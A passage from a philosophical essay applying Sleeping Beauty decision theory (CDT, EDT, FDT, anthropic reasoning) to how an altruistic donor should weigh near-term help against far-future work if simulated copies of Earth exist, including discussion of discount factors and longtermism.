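The halfer thinks the waking bet is fair because she gives heads a probability of one half and considers only the £10 at stake now. The thirder thinks her own bet is fair because she gives tails a probability of two thirds and counts both wins, so her expected gain is ⅔ × £10 − ⅓ × £20 = £0.

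In 2004, Christopher Hitchcock published a Dutch book against halfers who use CDT. In *Putting a Value on Beauty* (2010), R. A. Briggs gave one against thirders who use EDT, and argued that CDT users should be thirders and EDT users should be halfers. In the donor's case, both pairings Briggs recommended give a ratio of 100.

Vincent Conitzer gives a simpler illustration in *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* (2017). Choosing Left pays 5 if the coin landed heads. Choosing Right pays 2 at each waking if it landed tails. On Sunday, a policy of choosing Left has an expected value of 2.5, compared with 2 for Right. But a thirder who uses EDT values Left at ⅓ × 5 = 5/3 and Right at ⅔ × 4 = 8/3, so she chooses Right.

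In *A Dutch book against sleeping beauties who are evidential decision theorists*, Conitzer (2015) constructs bets that evidential decision theorists would accept despite a guaranteed loss, whether they are halfers or thirders. His argument requires Beauty's choice to be evidence about what she would do in situations that look different to her but are symmetric.

Two coloured rooms and payoffs from Conitzer's 2017 paper illustrate the problem. Beauty is equally likely to wake once in a red room, once in a blue room, or once in each. Left pays 3 if she wakes only once, and Right pays 2 at each waking if she wakes twice. The expected payoff is ⅔ × 3 = 2 for a policy of choosing Left and ⅓ × 4 = 4/3 for a policy of choosing Right.

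Suppose she wakes in a red room. She rules out the possibility that she wakes only in a blue room and gives probability one half to each of the other two. Thirders also get one half, since each remaining possibility contains one red waking. If she expects to choose the same way in both rooms, EDT values Left at 1.5 and Right at 2, so she chooses Right. Her update already favored waking twice, because it ruled out half of the cases in which she wakes once and none of those in which she wakes twice, and she then counted both wakings when valuing her options.

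Donors could easily make this mistake. Suppose each Earth has one of a billion equally likely newspaper headlines, and the headline does not affect the donors' choice. If there is only one Earth, there is a one-in-a-billion chance that anyone sees a particular headline. If there are 10^26 Earths, someone is certain to see it. A donor who rules out the worlds in which nobody sees her headline therefore raises the odds of simulations from 1 to 99 to about 10 million to 1. If she then counts every donor, including those with other headlines, L/S falls from 100 to about 1.

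She can avoid this by using her prior credences, and she can still take relevant evidence into account. Suppose donors read a study of whether simulations exist, which reaches the right answer on nine Earths out of ten. A donor whose copy concludes that they do could keep her prior credences and count only the donors who read the same result, which increases the relative weight of simulations ninefold. She could instead multiply her odds that simulations exist by nine and count all the donors, which has the same effect. If she updated her odds and also counted only the donors with her result, she would use the study twice and increase the relative weight by a factor of 81.

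Recent work on Sleeping Beauty mostly concerns what Beauty should believe. Milano argues in *Bayesian Beauty* that the thirder position fits standard Bayesian reasoning and that this explains why it avoids Dutch books spread over time. The thirder in our table loses because she also counts both wins. In *A Nightmare for Lewisian Halfers*, Ackermans (2026) imagines that Beauty dreams before she wakes. While dreaming, she gives heads a probability of one half, and learning that the researchers have woken her today lowers that probability. For example, if she gave each combination of coin and day a probability of one quarter, waking would rule out Tuesday after heads and lower her probability of heads to one third.

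If these arguments for thirding succeed, a causal decision theorist should get a ratio of 100, and she does not need the argument from base reality. An evidential decision theorist who accepts them can hold thirder beliefs, but she should not use those beliefs in a calculation that also counts her copies.

### Anthropic decision theory

Armstrong avoids the dispute over credences by asking only what Beauty should do. In his anthropic decision theory, she uses the probability an outsider would assign to each world, accounts for how her choice is linked to her copies' choices, and picks the option with the best expected result.

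An agent can treat a link between her choice and a copy's as real if believing in it makes it true. Whether two copies both believe they will choose alike or both believe they will choose differently, they will reason the same way and choose alike, so only the first belief turns out true.

Her choice then depends on what she cares about. If she wants to maximise total welfare, she pays up to 67p for the coupon, because the gain after tails occurs twice. If she cares about the average welfare of her copies, she pays only up to 50p, because a gain of 20p each raises the average by 20p whether there is one copy or two. A selfish Beauty could pay up to either amount, depending on which possible people she regards as herself.

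A donor who adds up welfare across all Earths is like the total utilitarian, so her ratio is 100. If she cared about everyone in the universe, averaging their welfare instead would give the same ratio. Armstrong shows that an average utilitarian's price approaches 67p as the number of bystanders grows. In the donor's case, the rest of the far future contains about 10^30 units of experience, so averaging divides the effects of both interventions by the same population in both worlds.

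Armstrong's theory also makes it easier to accept the decisions that go with SIA. The usual objection to SIA is Bostrom's "presumptuous philosopher" thought experiment, in which physicists are about to test whether the universe contains a trillion observers or a trillion trillion trillion. The philosopher tells them the test is unnecessary, because SIA already favours the larger universe at odds of a trillion trillion to one. Carlsmith (2022), in *A Stranger Priority?*, defends SIA as the better view and suggests we consider accepting this implication.

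In Armstrong's theory, an altruistic philosopher would bet at those odds even if she didn't think the larger universe was more likely, because a trillion trillion times as many philosophers would win the same bet there. Similarly, our donor can stay 99% sure that there are no simulations while giving near-term help the weight that SIA would give it.

Causal decision theorists may not accept the argument for this theory. Armstrong assumes that Beauty can commit on Sunday to a policy for both days, which is plausible when the same person goes to sleep and wakes up. Donors on different Earths have no common earlier point at which to make such a commitment. To cover such cases, Armstrong adds the principle that agents facing the same choices, with the same results and probabilities, should choose the same way however their situation arose. Someone who thinks an actual commitment matters could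 reject this principle.

### Can CDT recover the best policy?

A causal decision theorist might still make the same choices because of her beliefs about where she is. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, study when this is possible. They call a policy *ex ante* optimal if it has the highest expected value before the agent finds herself in the problem. They calculate that value evidentially, by conditioning on the policy, so a causal decision theorist need not agree that she should aim for the optimal policy.

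They illustrate the approach with a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor is right 75% of the time. She tosses a coin. If it lands heads, she fills the opaque box at random. If it lands tails, she simulates you and fills the box if the simulation takes one box. A halfer assigns a probability of one quarter to being the simulation, and a thirder assigns one third. For a thirder who uses CDT and wants the real person to be rich, taking one box is worth ⅓ × $1,000,000 − ⅔ × $1,000, or about $332,667, more than taking both.

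Judged in advance, a policy of taking one box is worth $750,000 and a policy of taking both is worth $251,000. The difference of $499,000 is 1.5 times the thirder's figure, and 1.5 is the expected number of times that you or a simulation of you will choose. The donor's values follow the same pattern. They were 100 and 1 with SIA and CDT, and multiplying both by the expected 10^24 Earths gives the 10^26 and 10^24 that she gets by deciding for all copies.

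For exact copies, Cooper and colleagues restate a 1997 result by Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein. The policy that is best in advance is always acceptable to a thirder who uses CDT, meaning that if she expects to follow it, she sees no causal benefit in departing from it. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2022) worked out exactly which policies are acceptable in this sense in games of imperfect recall, where a player forgets something she once knew, as Beauty does.

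Passing the test does not guarantee that a policy is good. In an example from Cooper and colleagues, Dorothea plays a prisoner's dilemma against her twin Theodora, who has to decide twice without remembering the first time. Theodora counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times, and her chance of doing so rises with Dorothea's but never reaches 0 or 1. Three policies are acceptable to Dorothea under CDT with thirding:

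| Dorothea's chance of cooperating | Expected value to her |
|---|---|
| 0% | 2.08 |
| about 36% | 1.68 |
| about 88% | 2.19 |

The policies that pass include both the best possible policy and the worst. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023) explains this by showing that these policies are the points that satisfy a standard first-order condition for a maximum, which detects only the benefit of small changes. In *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024), Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues extend the analysis to games with several players.

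Cooper and colleagues also consider agents that resemble you without being exact copies. They describe the resemblance with a function from your probability of choosing an act to the other agent's. If the function is smooth enough to have a slope everywhere, they can construct self-locating beliefs that make the best policy acceptable under CDT. If it has sudden jumps, in some cases no reasonable beliefs will do this.

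Neither difficulty affects the choice between the two charities when the donors are exact copies. A donation on one Earth doesn't change what a donation achieves on another, so the total expected value changes at a constant rate as the donors become more likely to choose near-term help. Unless the interventions tie, only the better one passes the test. A causal decision theorist who uses SIA will therefore choose the same intervention as an impartial planner deciding in advance for every possible Earth.

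## Imperfect copies, and cases where the non-causal theories disagree

A donor's simulated counterparts may not be exact copies of her. In the Center on Long-Term Risk essay, Tomasik expects simulations run by different civilisations to differ in many small details, such as whether one neuron fires at a given moment. He argues that many of the people in them would still count as copies, because a brain that tolerates small disturbances makes the same choice either way. But larger differences could tip a close decision. If donors merely tend to choose alike, the L/S ratio depends on which donors resemble each other most.

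### Donors who only tend to agree

Let r be the probability that one donor helps in a certain way if another donor does, minus the probability that they help that way if the other doesn't. Suppose a donor on another Earth has a 70% chance of choosing near-term help if you choose it, and a 20% chance if you choose far-future work. Then r is 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5. For exact copies r is 1, and for donors whose choices are unrelated r is 0.

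Tomasik gives no formula for this case, but we can derive one. Suppose a donor who uses EDT lives in one of a great many simulations. Her correlation with the other simulated donors is r_s, and her correlation with the donor in base reality is r_b.

1. If she chooses near-term help, each of about NF simulated donors becomes more likely to choose it by r_s. So S is about r_s × NF. (Her own Earth and the real one add too little to matter.)
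2. If she chooses far-future work, the real donor becomes more likely to choose it by r_b. So L is about r_b × NTD.
3. Dividing L by S cancels N.

**L/S ≈ (r_b / r_s) × TD/F**

The two correlations affect the ranking of near-term help and far-future work only through their ratio. If both correlations were 0.01, each option would be worth a hundredth as much as with exact copies, so the ranking would stay the same.

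The correlations could easily differ. If simulators use the same shortcuts to model human brains, simulated people may resemble one another more than they resemble real people. With an r_b of 0.1 and an r_s of 0.5, L/S falls to a fifth of TD/F. Tomasik's 2016 estimate then drops from 10^7 to 2 × 10^6, which hardly changes the conclusion. But the interventions tied under the figures from his LessWrong comment, so there the same change makes near-term help five times better.

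A real donor gets a very different answer. She does the far-future work herself, so L is the full NTD, while her choice raises the chance of near-term help on each simulated Earth by only 0.1. The next table uses the comment's figures and an N of 10^30:

| | L | S | L/S |
|---|---|---|---|
| A donor who knows she is simulated | 10^25 | 5 × 10^25 | 0.2 |
| A donor who knows she is real | 10^26 | 10^25 | 10 |
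| Everyone follows the same advice | 10^26 | 10^26 | 1 |

Unlike with exact copies, it now matters which Earth the donor is on, and she doesn't know which it is. If she gives every Earth the same probability, she is almost certain that she is simulated and gets a ratio of 0.2. But someone writing a single piece of advice for all the donors would be indifferent between the interventions.

### One procedure for simulated people and another for real ones

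Tomasik considers an extreme version of this problem, in which all the simulated people share one decision procedure and the real people have a different one. Nobody can tell by introspection which procedure they have. In our notation, r_s is 1 and r_b is 0.

He suggests giving equal odds to each procedure the donor might be running. She then has a one-half chance of running the real procedure and affecting one Earth and its far future, and a one-half chance of running the simulated procedure and affecting NF Earths that have no far future. L is therefore ½ × NTD and S is ½ × (1 + NF). The halves cancel, so L/S is NTD/(NF + 1), as it was for perfect copies.

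She could instead assign equal probability to being each individual. Her chance of being real is then 1/(NF + 1), so L is NTD/(NF + 1). Her chance of being simulated is NF/(NF + 1), in which case she helps on NF Earths. S is therefore (1 + (NF)²)/(NF + 1), and L/S is NTD/(1 + (NF)²). When NF is large, this is smaller than Tomasik's ratio by a factor of about NF, the number of simulated copies.

Suppose N is 10^6, F is 10^-3 and T × D is 10^-3. There are 1,000 simulated Earths for the one real Earth, and far-future work on the real Earth is worth 1,000.

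| | L | S | L/S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odds per procedure | 500 | 500.5 | about 1 |
| Odds per individual, counting copies | about 1 | about 999 | about 0.001 |
| Odds per individual, counting only her own effects | about 1 | 1 | about 1 |
| Totals seen in advance | 1,000 | 1,001 | about 1 |

The last row gives what all 1,001 donors would achieve if they chose the same intervention. Odds per procedure match it. Odds per individual match it only if the donor ignores her copies, as she would under CDT. If she also counts her copies, she uses the number of simulations twice, the same mistake that combining SIA with EDT led to earlier.

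Tomasik found the same ratio in each case he tried, but said he hadn't checked every case. The ratio is the same for any number of procedures if each procedure gets equal odds and the donor counts everyone who runs hers, because each person then enters the sum once, with the same weight. For example, suppose 900 of the simulated donors share one procedure and 100 share another. The three procedures get odds of one third each, L is a third of 1,000, and S is a third of 1 + 900 + 100.

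Equal odds per procedure are harder to accept as *probabilities*. A donor who thought she had a one-half chance of being real would accept an even bet on it, and if all 1,001 donors did so, 1,000 of them would lose. Tomasik calls his approach naive and says he is still confused about the problem. A donor can avoid the bad bets by using the equal odds only as weights for deciding on behalf of everyone, while still believing that she is probably simulated.

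The number of simulated Earths is also less certain in this case. Tomasik's formula assumes that simulators simulate each kind of civilisation in proportion to how common it is in base reality. He notes that this assumption is less plausible if the simulated people have a procedure that no real person has.

Some people might know whether they are simulated. If simulators had put miracles into our world, or given it physical laws found nowhere in base reality, we would have almost no real counterparts, and far-future work would achieve very little. But human decisions might depend on quantum effects that require too much computation to simulate, in which case exact copies might exist only in base reality. Simulators could instead grow biological brains and connect them to a virtual world. They could also rebuild a planet to look like Earth and fake the signals from space, though Tomasik doubts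 that many would waste a planet on one simulation. His argument doesn't require exact copies, as long as many simulated people believe they are in base reality.

### Links that EDT counts and FDT does not

Under EDT, any correlation counts if it remains after the donor accounts for everything she knows. MacDermott and colleagues point out that one can estimate such correlations by observing similar agents. But nobody can observe donors on simulated Earths, so an estimate of r has to come from people here.

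Such an estimate can easily be too high. Suppose half of all donors love animals and choose near-term help 80% of the time, and the other half choose it 20% of the time. We pair each donor with someone of the same type. If one member of a pair chooses near-term help, there is a 68% chance that the other does too. If she chooses far-future work, the chance that the other chooses near-term help is 32%. We would therefore estimate r as the difference, 0.36. But a donor who already knows that she loves animals expects her partner to choose near-term help 80% of the time whatever she does, so for her r is 0.

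This is the tickle reply applied to donors. As with exact copies, it doesn't remove every correlation. The philosopher Hayden Wilkinson points out in *Can an evidentialist be risk-averse?* (2022) that similar people also respond to their desires in similar ways. In the example, r would stay above 0 if the animal lovers also weighed close decisions in similar ways.

FDT counts only the donors who run the same procedure as you. Suppose that of 1,000 simulated donors, 100 (including you) run exactly your procedure and the other 900 each have a correlation of 0.3 with you. If you choose near-term help, your choice counts for 100 + 0.3 × 900 = 370 Earths under EDT and 100 under FDT.

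EDT and FDT can also rank the interventions differently. Suppose you know that your procedure runs only in simulations and your correlation with the real donor is also 0.3. Let far-future work on the real Earth be worth 10,000. Under EDT, L is 3,000 and S is about 370, so far-future work is about eight times better. Under FDT, L is 0 because the real donor's choice does not depend on your procedure, so near-term help is better.

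The disagreement largely disappears if the agent doesn't know which procedure she runs. A functional decision theorist who considers each procedure equally likely gets an L/S of about 10 in this example, so she also prefers far-future work.

### When a choice is news about how many simulations exist

Under EDT, the donor's choice can be evidence about how many other donors there are, as well as what they do.

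*Simulation argument meets decision theory*, by the LessWrong contributor pallas, describes a game in which a player can press "sim" or "not sim". If the original player presses "sim", a computer creates 1,000 copies of her who seem to face the same choice. The original receives $10 for "sim" and $9 for "not sim". Each copy receives $2 for "sim" and $1 for "not sim". A copy who presses "sim" doesn't create more copies. Every player cares only about her own money.

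Under CDT, the player presses "sim", because it pays her $1 more whether she is the original or a copy. Under EDT, she presses "not sim", because then there are no copies, so she must be the original and will get $9. If she presses "sim", she has a 1 in 1,001 chance of being the original, and her expected payment is ($10 + 1,000 × $2)/1,001, or about $2.01.

One commenter objected that pressing "sim" lowers the player's expected payment only by changing what she knows. The original gets $10 if she presses "sim" and $9 if she doesn't, and creating copies doesn't reduce her payment. The commenter compared pressing "sim" to erasing the evidence for global warming, which would lower people's estimates of the risk of catastrophe but not the risk itself.

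FDT's recommendation to a selfish player depends on what she wants. She controls whether the copies exist, since the original runs the same procedure she does. She should press "sim" if she cares about the original's payment, but "not sim" if she cares about the average payment of the people she might turn out to be. An altruist who adds up everyone's money would press "sim" under all three theories, because it produces $2,010 in total instead of $9.

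Another commenter in the thread proposed a practical use for this kind of reasoning, in which people commit to building ancestor simulations whose inhabitants receive a pleasant afterlife when they appear to die. Anyone who made the commitment would then have more reason to expect an afterlife herself. For example, suppose a civilisation runs three such simulations if it commits and none if it doesn't. A person who commits then has a three-quarters chance of being in one, and so of having an afterlife.

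The comparison with erasing evidence also applies here. The people in base reality die without an afterlife whether or not they commit. The commitment creates three more populations but doesn't benefit the original one. A selfish person who uses EDT still welcomes the news, while one who uses CDT sees no benefit to herself. Greene's Margaret reasons like the EDT user when she refuses to run her program because running it would suggest that she is simulated. Thomas also points out that worlds containing simulations tend to be in or near base reality, so anyone who sees the simulations actually running has less reason to hope for an afterlife.

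A second, moral objection was that deliberately creating the simulations would be cruel, because they would have to reproduce the miseries of our world to be convincing. The proposer called this by far the strongest argument against the idea, but replied that it doesn't affect the decision theory, since a purely selfish person would still have reason to make the commitment.

News of this kind can also distort altruistic choices. Suppose that civilisations whose members care about their contemporaries also tend to be interested in their own history, and so run more simulations. If donors choose far-future work, there are 1,000 simulated Earths with 100 units of suffering each, for a total of 100,000. If they choose near-term help, they reduce the suffering on each Earth to 99 units, but their choice is evidence that there are 1,200 simulated Earths, for a total of 118,800. Leaving the far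 future aside, a donor who uses EDT and wants less suffering has a reason not to help, even though her help reduces suffering on every Earth that exists. Under FDT, she counts the extra Earths only if their number depends on her decision procedure.

### Hedging between the theories

*The Evidentialist's Wager* (MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues, 2021) argues that altruists who are unsure which decision theory is right should usually act as if EDT were correct, even if they think CDT is much more likely. The argument has two premises. The first is that people who are unsure about decision theory should give more weight to the theory on which more is at stake. The second is that correlated agents raise the stakes for EDT but not for CDT.

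In one version of Newcomb's problem, the boxes contain medicine. The first box holds one dose of a cure for a fatal disease. The second holds ten doses if a 99% reliable predictor expected you to take it alone, and is empty otherwise. Under CDT, taking both boxes is better by one life. Under EDT, taking only the second box saves 9.9 lives in expectation and taking both saves 1.1, a difference of 8.8 lives.

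You can hedge by multiplying each theory's expected value by your credence in that theory and adding the results. With 99% credence in CDT and 1% in EDT, the weighted advantage of taking two boxes is 0.99 lives, and that of taking one box is 0.088. But other people may face similar problems, and your choice may be evidence about theirs. If your taking one box makes each of them 1% more likely to do the same, 1,025 such people are enough to make one box the better choice. The same reasoning applies if you are unsure between CDT and FDT and enough of these people run the same decision procedure as you.

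MacAskill and colleagues support hedging with several examples. In one, you can pay $5 for a book from the future that proves which decision theory is correct. Refusing seems reckless when lives are at stake, but if you should follow whichever theory is correct, the book is a waste of money, because each theory already tells you what to do. They also report a study in which people were more likely to take one box when the stakes were higher for EDT.

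Hedging makes no difference to a donor if the theories rank her options the same way. With perfect copies and a known F, CDT, EDT and FDT always agreed on the ranking, so the enormous stakes under EDT could not change her choice of charity. The Wager could matter when F is uncertain or the copies are imperfect.

Even then, it does not always favour EDT by much. One example is the donor who thinks there is a 1% chance of simulations, and whose T × D is 10^-7. If she combines CDT with SSA and a narrow reference class, far-future work is better by about 10^23. If she uses EDT with her prior credences, near-term help is better by about 9 × 10^23. The stakes are only nine times higher under EDT, so she needs a credence of about 10% in EDT before near-term help becomes the better hedge. The stakes under CDT are already very large here because there may be no simulations.

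The difference is far greater with imperfect copies. If we keep the comment's figures, including an N of 10^30, but double T × D to 2 × 10^-4, far-future work is worth 2 and near-term help 1 under CDT. Under EDT, for a donor who is almost sure that she is simulated, with an r_b of 0.1 and an r_s of 0.5, L is 2 × 10^25 and S is 5 × 10^25. A credence in EDT of one in 10^25 would then be enough to favour near-term help.

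That should worry anyone who rejects far-future fanaticism for relying on tiny probabilities. MacAskill and colleagues recommend hedging when the credences are not very different, so their advice would not cover this case. The EDT figures also depend on a way of counting copies that conflicts with the totals seen in advance. If all the donors followed the same advice, far-future work would be twice as good, and there would be nothing to hedge against. The Wager gives great weight to whatever EDT is taken to recommend, so it magnifies mistakes in applying EDT.

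Critics can also reject hedging itself. A donor who is unsure which decision theory is correct should presumably also be unsure how to act under that uncertainty, then unsure how to handle this second uncertainty, and so on without end. One rival rule, My Favourite Theory, is to follow whichever theory you find most likely. MacAskill and colleagues admit that they cannot rule out this rule, and they regard it as an open question whether people ought to hedge.

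Another complaint is that their method of comparing stakes favours EDT from the start. They assume that an outcome has the same value under both theories, which is plausible because the theories disagree about probabilities, not about what matters. To show that the method doesn't always favour EDT, they imagine that you have an evil twin who faces a similar choice with half as much money and gives his winnings to a harmful charity. His choice always matches yours, so it cancels half the good that EDT credits you with. EDT's stakes fall to $4,800, while CDT's stay at $10,000.

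### Whether an altruist who uses EDT can avoid risks

Near-term help may appeal to a donor because it is more likely to succeed. A risk-averse donor can prefer a probable small benefit to an unlikely large one, even if the large one has the higher expected value. Wilkinson argues that altruists who accept EDT cannot be risk-averse in practice.

Suppose a risk-averse person can save one life for certain or take a 1 in 37 chance of saving 38. The gamble saves about 1.03 lives on average. She might value an outcome at the square root of the number of lives saved, so that the safe option is worth 1 to her and the gamble about 0.17. But suppose that 1,000 people face separate gambles of this kind and all choose as she does. If they play safe, they save 1,000 lives, which she values at about 31.6. If they gamble, they save about 1,027 on average, and the expected value to her is about 31.9. She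 should then gamble, because the good and bad luck mostly cancel out.

The number of people required depends on the form of risk aversion. Another rule, based on the philosopher Lara Buchak's approach, in effect values a gamble at the average result of trying it twice, independently, and keeping the worse outcome. Wilkinson says that 1,000 repetitions are enough for this rule too, but we calculate that it takes more than 16,000. He acknowledges that no finite number of people is enough to overcome some forms of risk aversion.

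He therefore relies on the possibility that the universe is infinite, as several leading cosmological theories imply. Infinitely many people would then face choices like yours. If the gambles are independent, the option with the higher expected value is certain to produce the better outcome overall, so even a very cautious person should choose it. He thinks weak correlations are enough, and that people who tend to do the opposite of what you do don't matter if they are in the minority. Your position would be surprisingly special if most people facing such choices tended to do the opposite.

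A believer in EDT could resist the argument by denying that distant events matter as much as nearby ones, or that her choice is evidence about distant people once she knows her own desires. Wilkinson finds both replies hard to defend. He adds that anyone who finds risk neutrality absurd can treat the argument as a reason to reject EDT. Comparing infinite worlds is also a problem. Wilkinson does it by adding up value over larger and larger regions of space and time. MacAskill and colleagues use a similar method to extend the Wager to an infinite universe, but concede that it conflicts with the very plausible principle that if the same people exist in two worlds and each is at least as well off in the first, the first is at least as good.

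Simulated copies remove less risk than Wilkinson's argument might suggest. If there are 10^24 simulated Earths and one real one, donors give near-term help on all of them, but their far-future work can succeed only on the real one. The risk of far-future work would average out only if there were many real Earths.

Some risks do not average out even then. Wilkinson allows the outcomes of different people's choices to be linked, provided that the links fade to nothing between people who are far enough apart. Uncertainty about whether a particular civilisation runs ancestor simulations may meet this condition, but uncertainty about whether digital minds can be conscious does not, because the answer is presumably the same everywhere. If digital minds cannot be conscious, near-term help fails in every simulation at once, so a risk-averse donor can still take that possibility into account under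 EDT, however many copies she has.

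## Choosing the discount for far-future outcomes

When there are many simulated Earths, L/S is close to TD/F, so dividing D by ten makes far-future work about ten times less valuable relative to near-term help. Before choosing D, a donor has to separate three things that people call discounting.

Suppose she pays for a campaign against running detailed simulations of ecosystems. She may doubt that it will reduce suffering at all, and she may expect later generations to undo it after a few centuries. D covers both. She may also care less about suffering in the year 5000 than about suffering today, just because it is later. Philosophers call this pure time preference. It needs its own factor because it is a moral attitude, not an estimate of what will happen.

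### Where Tomasik's figure comes from

In the Center on Long-Term Risk essay, Tomasik gets his discount D of 10^-3 by multiplying two factors: 0.1 for doubt about whether an act helps or harms, and 0.01 for a person's weaker influence on distant generations.

He thinks someone could plausibly be 75% confident that an act will reduce wild-animal populations in the short run, with a 25% chance that it will increase them. If the possible benefit and harm are equally large, the act is worth 75% − 25% = 50% as much as a certain success. On many far-future questions his confidence is more like 53%, so an act is worth only 53% − 47% = 6% as much. Dividing 6% by 50% gives 0.12, which he rounds to 0.1.

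This factor depends equally on near-term and far-future confidence. The next table varies both and keeps his other figures (0.01 for later generations, T = 10^4 and F = 10^-6). Only the first row uses his confidence levels.

| Near-term confidence | Far-future confidence | Factor for direction | D | L/S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 53% | 0.12 | 1.2 × 10^-3 | 1.2 × 10^7 |
| 75% | 60% | 0.4 | 4 × 10^-3 | 4 × 10^7 |
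| 75% | 50.1% | 0.004 | 4 × 10^-5 | 4 × 10^5 |
| 55% | 53% | 0.6 | 6 × 10^-3 | 6 × 10^7 |

The last row may be realistic for wild animals, since changing an ecosystem can have unintended effects. The third row shows how fragile the estimate is, because few people can tell 53% confidence from 50.1%.

Research on forecasting offers limited help. The psychologist Philip Tetlock found that the accuracy of experts' predictions declined toward chance about five years out, though the philosopher Tarsney (2019) points out in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* that it remained significantly above chance. In the version published in *Synthese*, Tarsney notes that he knows of no collection of forecasts that looks more than a century ahead. So nobody can check a figure like 53% against a track record.

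Tomasik's factor of 0.01 comes from comparing how much one person can influence now and later. An altruist in a rich country can have more than a one-in-seven-billion share of the influence over experience on Earth today, for example by changing how much wilderness there is. Her share of influence over the far future may be smaller, because later generations will have their own values and may override her decisions. Even artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do the full range of intellectual work that people do, may not adopt earlier humans' values or may not keep the values it starts with. Tomasik suggests that preserving goals could be very difficult, or could be a disadvantage in a race against aliens.

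His earlier LessWrong comment used a single discount of 10^-6 for uncertainty about what the far future will look like, failures to preserve goals, and unforeseen events, without breaking it into parts. If doubt about direction contributes a factor of 0.1, the remaining factor is 10^-5. A donor who accepts this remaining factor must think there is at most a one-in-100,000 chance that her influence will last at full strength.

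A reader of the comment objected that a discount of several orders of magnitude was hard to reconcile with Tomasik's own earlier view. Tomasik had defended efforts to spread good values by saying that a single power might come to dominate the world, and that such a regime could be stable enough to carry early influence forward to our distant descendants.

The objection is a good reason to raise the factor for later generations. If influence were certain to last at full strength, that factor would be 1, D would be 0.1, and Tomasik's L/S ratio would rise from 10^7 to 10^9. But a stable regime would not reduce doubt about the direction of that influence and, if anything, would make a mistake harder to correct.

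### Effects that fade at a constant rate

Tarsney tests longtermism, the view that what we ought to do depends mainly on effects on the far future, by asking how quickly those effects would have to fade for near-term help to be better. In the published version, he compares two ways to spend $1 million. Public health programmes in poor countries would add 10,000 years of healthy life. Research on preventing pandemics would slightly raise the probability, p, that a civilisation still exists 1,000 years from now.

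He deliberately chooses a low value for p. He assumes that if all of humanity worked on nothing else for 1,000 years, it could raise its chance of surviving that long by one percentage point. People will work about 10^16 hours in that time, and $1 million pays for about 20,000 of them. The research therefore gets 2 × 10^-12 of the total effort, so p is 2 × 10^-14.

The research stops making a difference once some later event settles the matter regardless of what the research achieved. A catastrophe could destroy the civilisation that the research had saved. Or, if humanity had died out, another species could have built a civilisation in its place. Tarsney calls these exogenous nullifying events, and assumes that they occur at a constant rate of r per year from 1,000 years ahead onwards. The probability that none has occurred after a further t years is e^(−rt). If v(t) is the value of having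 a civilisation in year t, the research is worth

**p × ∫ v(t) e^(−rt) dt**

where the integral runs until the universe or the solar system can no longer support life. If r is one in 10,000, there is a 37% chance that the research still matters after 10,000 years, but only a 0.005% chance after 100,000 years.

Thornley, in *Summary*, reports the values of r below which the research is better than the health programmes:

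| Assumption about the future | Research is better if r is below |
|---|---|
| Civilisation spreads through space | 0.000135 a year |
| Civilisation stays on Earth at its present size | 0.000000012 a year |
| Civilisation stays on Earth, with more generous assumptions | 0.006 a year |

The generous assumptions are that the research reduces near-term risk by one in ten billion and that a future civilisation on Earth supports 100 times as much value as today's. In the 2019 version of his paper, Tarsney was fairly confident that r is below 0.01, but saw no clear reason to rule out rates as low as 10^-20. The threshold for a spacefaring civilisation therefore seems fairly easy to meet, but the strict threshold for an Earth-bound one does not.

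### From a rate of fading to a value of D

Tarsney does not calculate D, but averaging e^(−rt) over all far-future experience gives the part of D that represents fading. In the next table, we assume a future of 10^10 years. In the middle column, every year contains the same amount of experience. In the last column, the amount grows with the cube of time, as it roughly would if civilisation spread in every direction at a constant speed.

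| r per year | Fading factor, constant size | Fading factor, cubic growth |
|---|---|---|
| 10^-4 | 10^-6 | 2 × 10^-23 |
| 10^-6 | 10^-4 | 2 × 10^-15 |
| 10^-8 | 0.01 | 2 × 10^-7 |
| 10^-10 | 0.63 | 0.46 |
| 10^-12 | almost 1 | almost 1 |

Tomasik's discount factor of 0.01 corresponds to a one-in-100-million chance each year that the effect ends, if the amount of experience per year stays constant. If that amount grows cubically, the same annual chance gives a far smaller factor, because most of the experience comes late, when the effect has probably ended.

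With constant fading, a longer future also makes the near-term intervention more valuable. Suppose r is 10^-8 and a future of constant size lasts ten times as long. N rises tenfold and D falls to a tenth of its earlier value, so far-future work is worth the same as before. But if F stays the same, near-term help succeeds on ten times as many simulated Earths, so L/S falls to a tenth of its earlier value. With a fixed D, L/S would hardly change.

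A donor who takes r from Tarsney must avoid counting extinction twice. N is the *expected* amount of far-future experience, so it already allows for civilisations that die out. Suppose there is a 50% chance that humanity dies out before the far future, and a 50% chance that later generations undo her work if it survives. Her expected effect is a quarter of what it would be if both survival and persistence were certain. If she halves N for extinction and then sets D at a quarter, she gets an eighth. D should include only events that end her influence on far-future experience without ending the experience itself.

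The constant rate is also uncertain, and the average fading factor depends mostly on the lowest possible rates. Suppose there is a 99% chance that r is 10^-4 and a 1% chance that it is 10^-12. In a future of constant size, the average fading factor is almost exactly 0.01, and nearly all of it comes from the 1% chance that effects last. Tomasik's 0.01 can also be read as a small chance of lasting influence and a large chance of almost none.

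Tarsney finds the same pattern. In Thornley's example, there is a one-in-1,000 chance that civilisation spreads through space. If it does, there is a one-in-1,000 chance that r is at most one in a million, and a one-in-a-million chance that each star supports 10^25 lives. On these assumptions, the research is over 100 billion times better than the health programmes. If the last two chances are independent, this advantage depends on a scenario with a probability of about 10^-12. Tarsney considers reliance on such tiny probabilities a reason for caution about longtermism. His comparison also leaves out simulated copies. A civilisation with 10^25 lives around each star could run many full-Earth simulations, so near-term help might also gain from that scenario.

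### Could early influence last?

Later change does not always erase earlier influence. Tarsney imagines that the quality of a society's values follows a random walk, getting better or worse by one step in each period with equal probability. A donor who improves the society's values by one step raises their expected quality by one step at every later date, even though the society keeps changing. Her influence fades only if something pulls societies toward the same values wherever they started. Anyone who expects our influence to fade because our descendants will change their minds therefore also has to argue that they would end up with much the same values whatever we did.

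The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill reply to the charge that long-term effects "wash out" by looking for states that tend to persist once the world enters them. Extinction is the clearest example, but they think some political arrangements could also last. MacAskill develops the idea in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). He accepts that civilisation has constantly changed so far, but denies that this shows it will keep changing, since a roulette ball also moves unpredictably until it settles into a slot.

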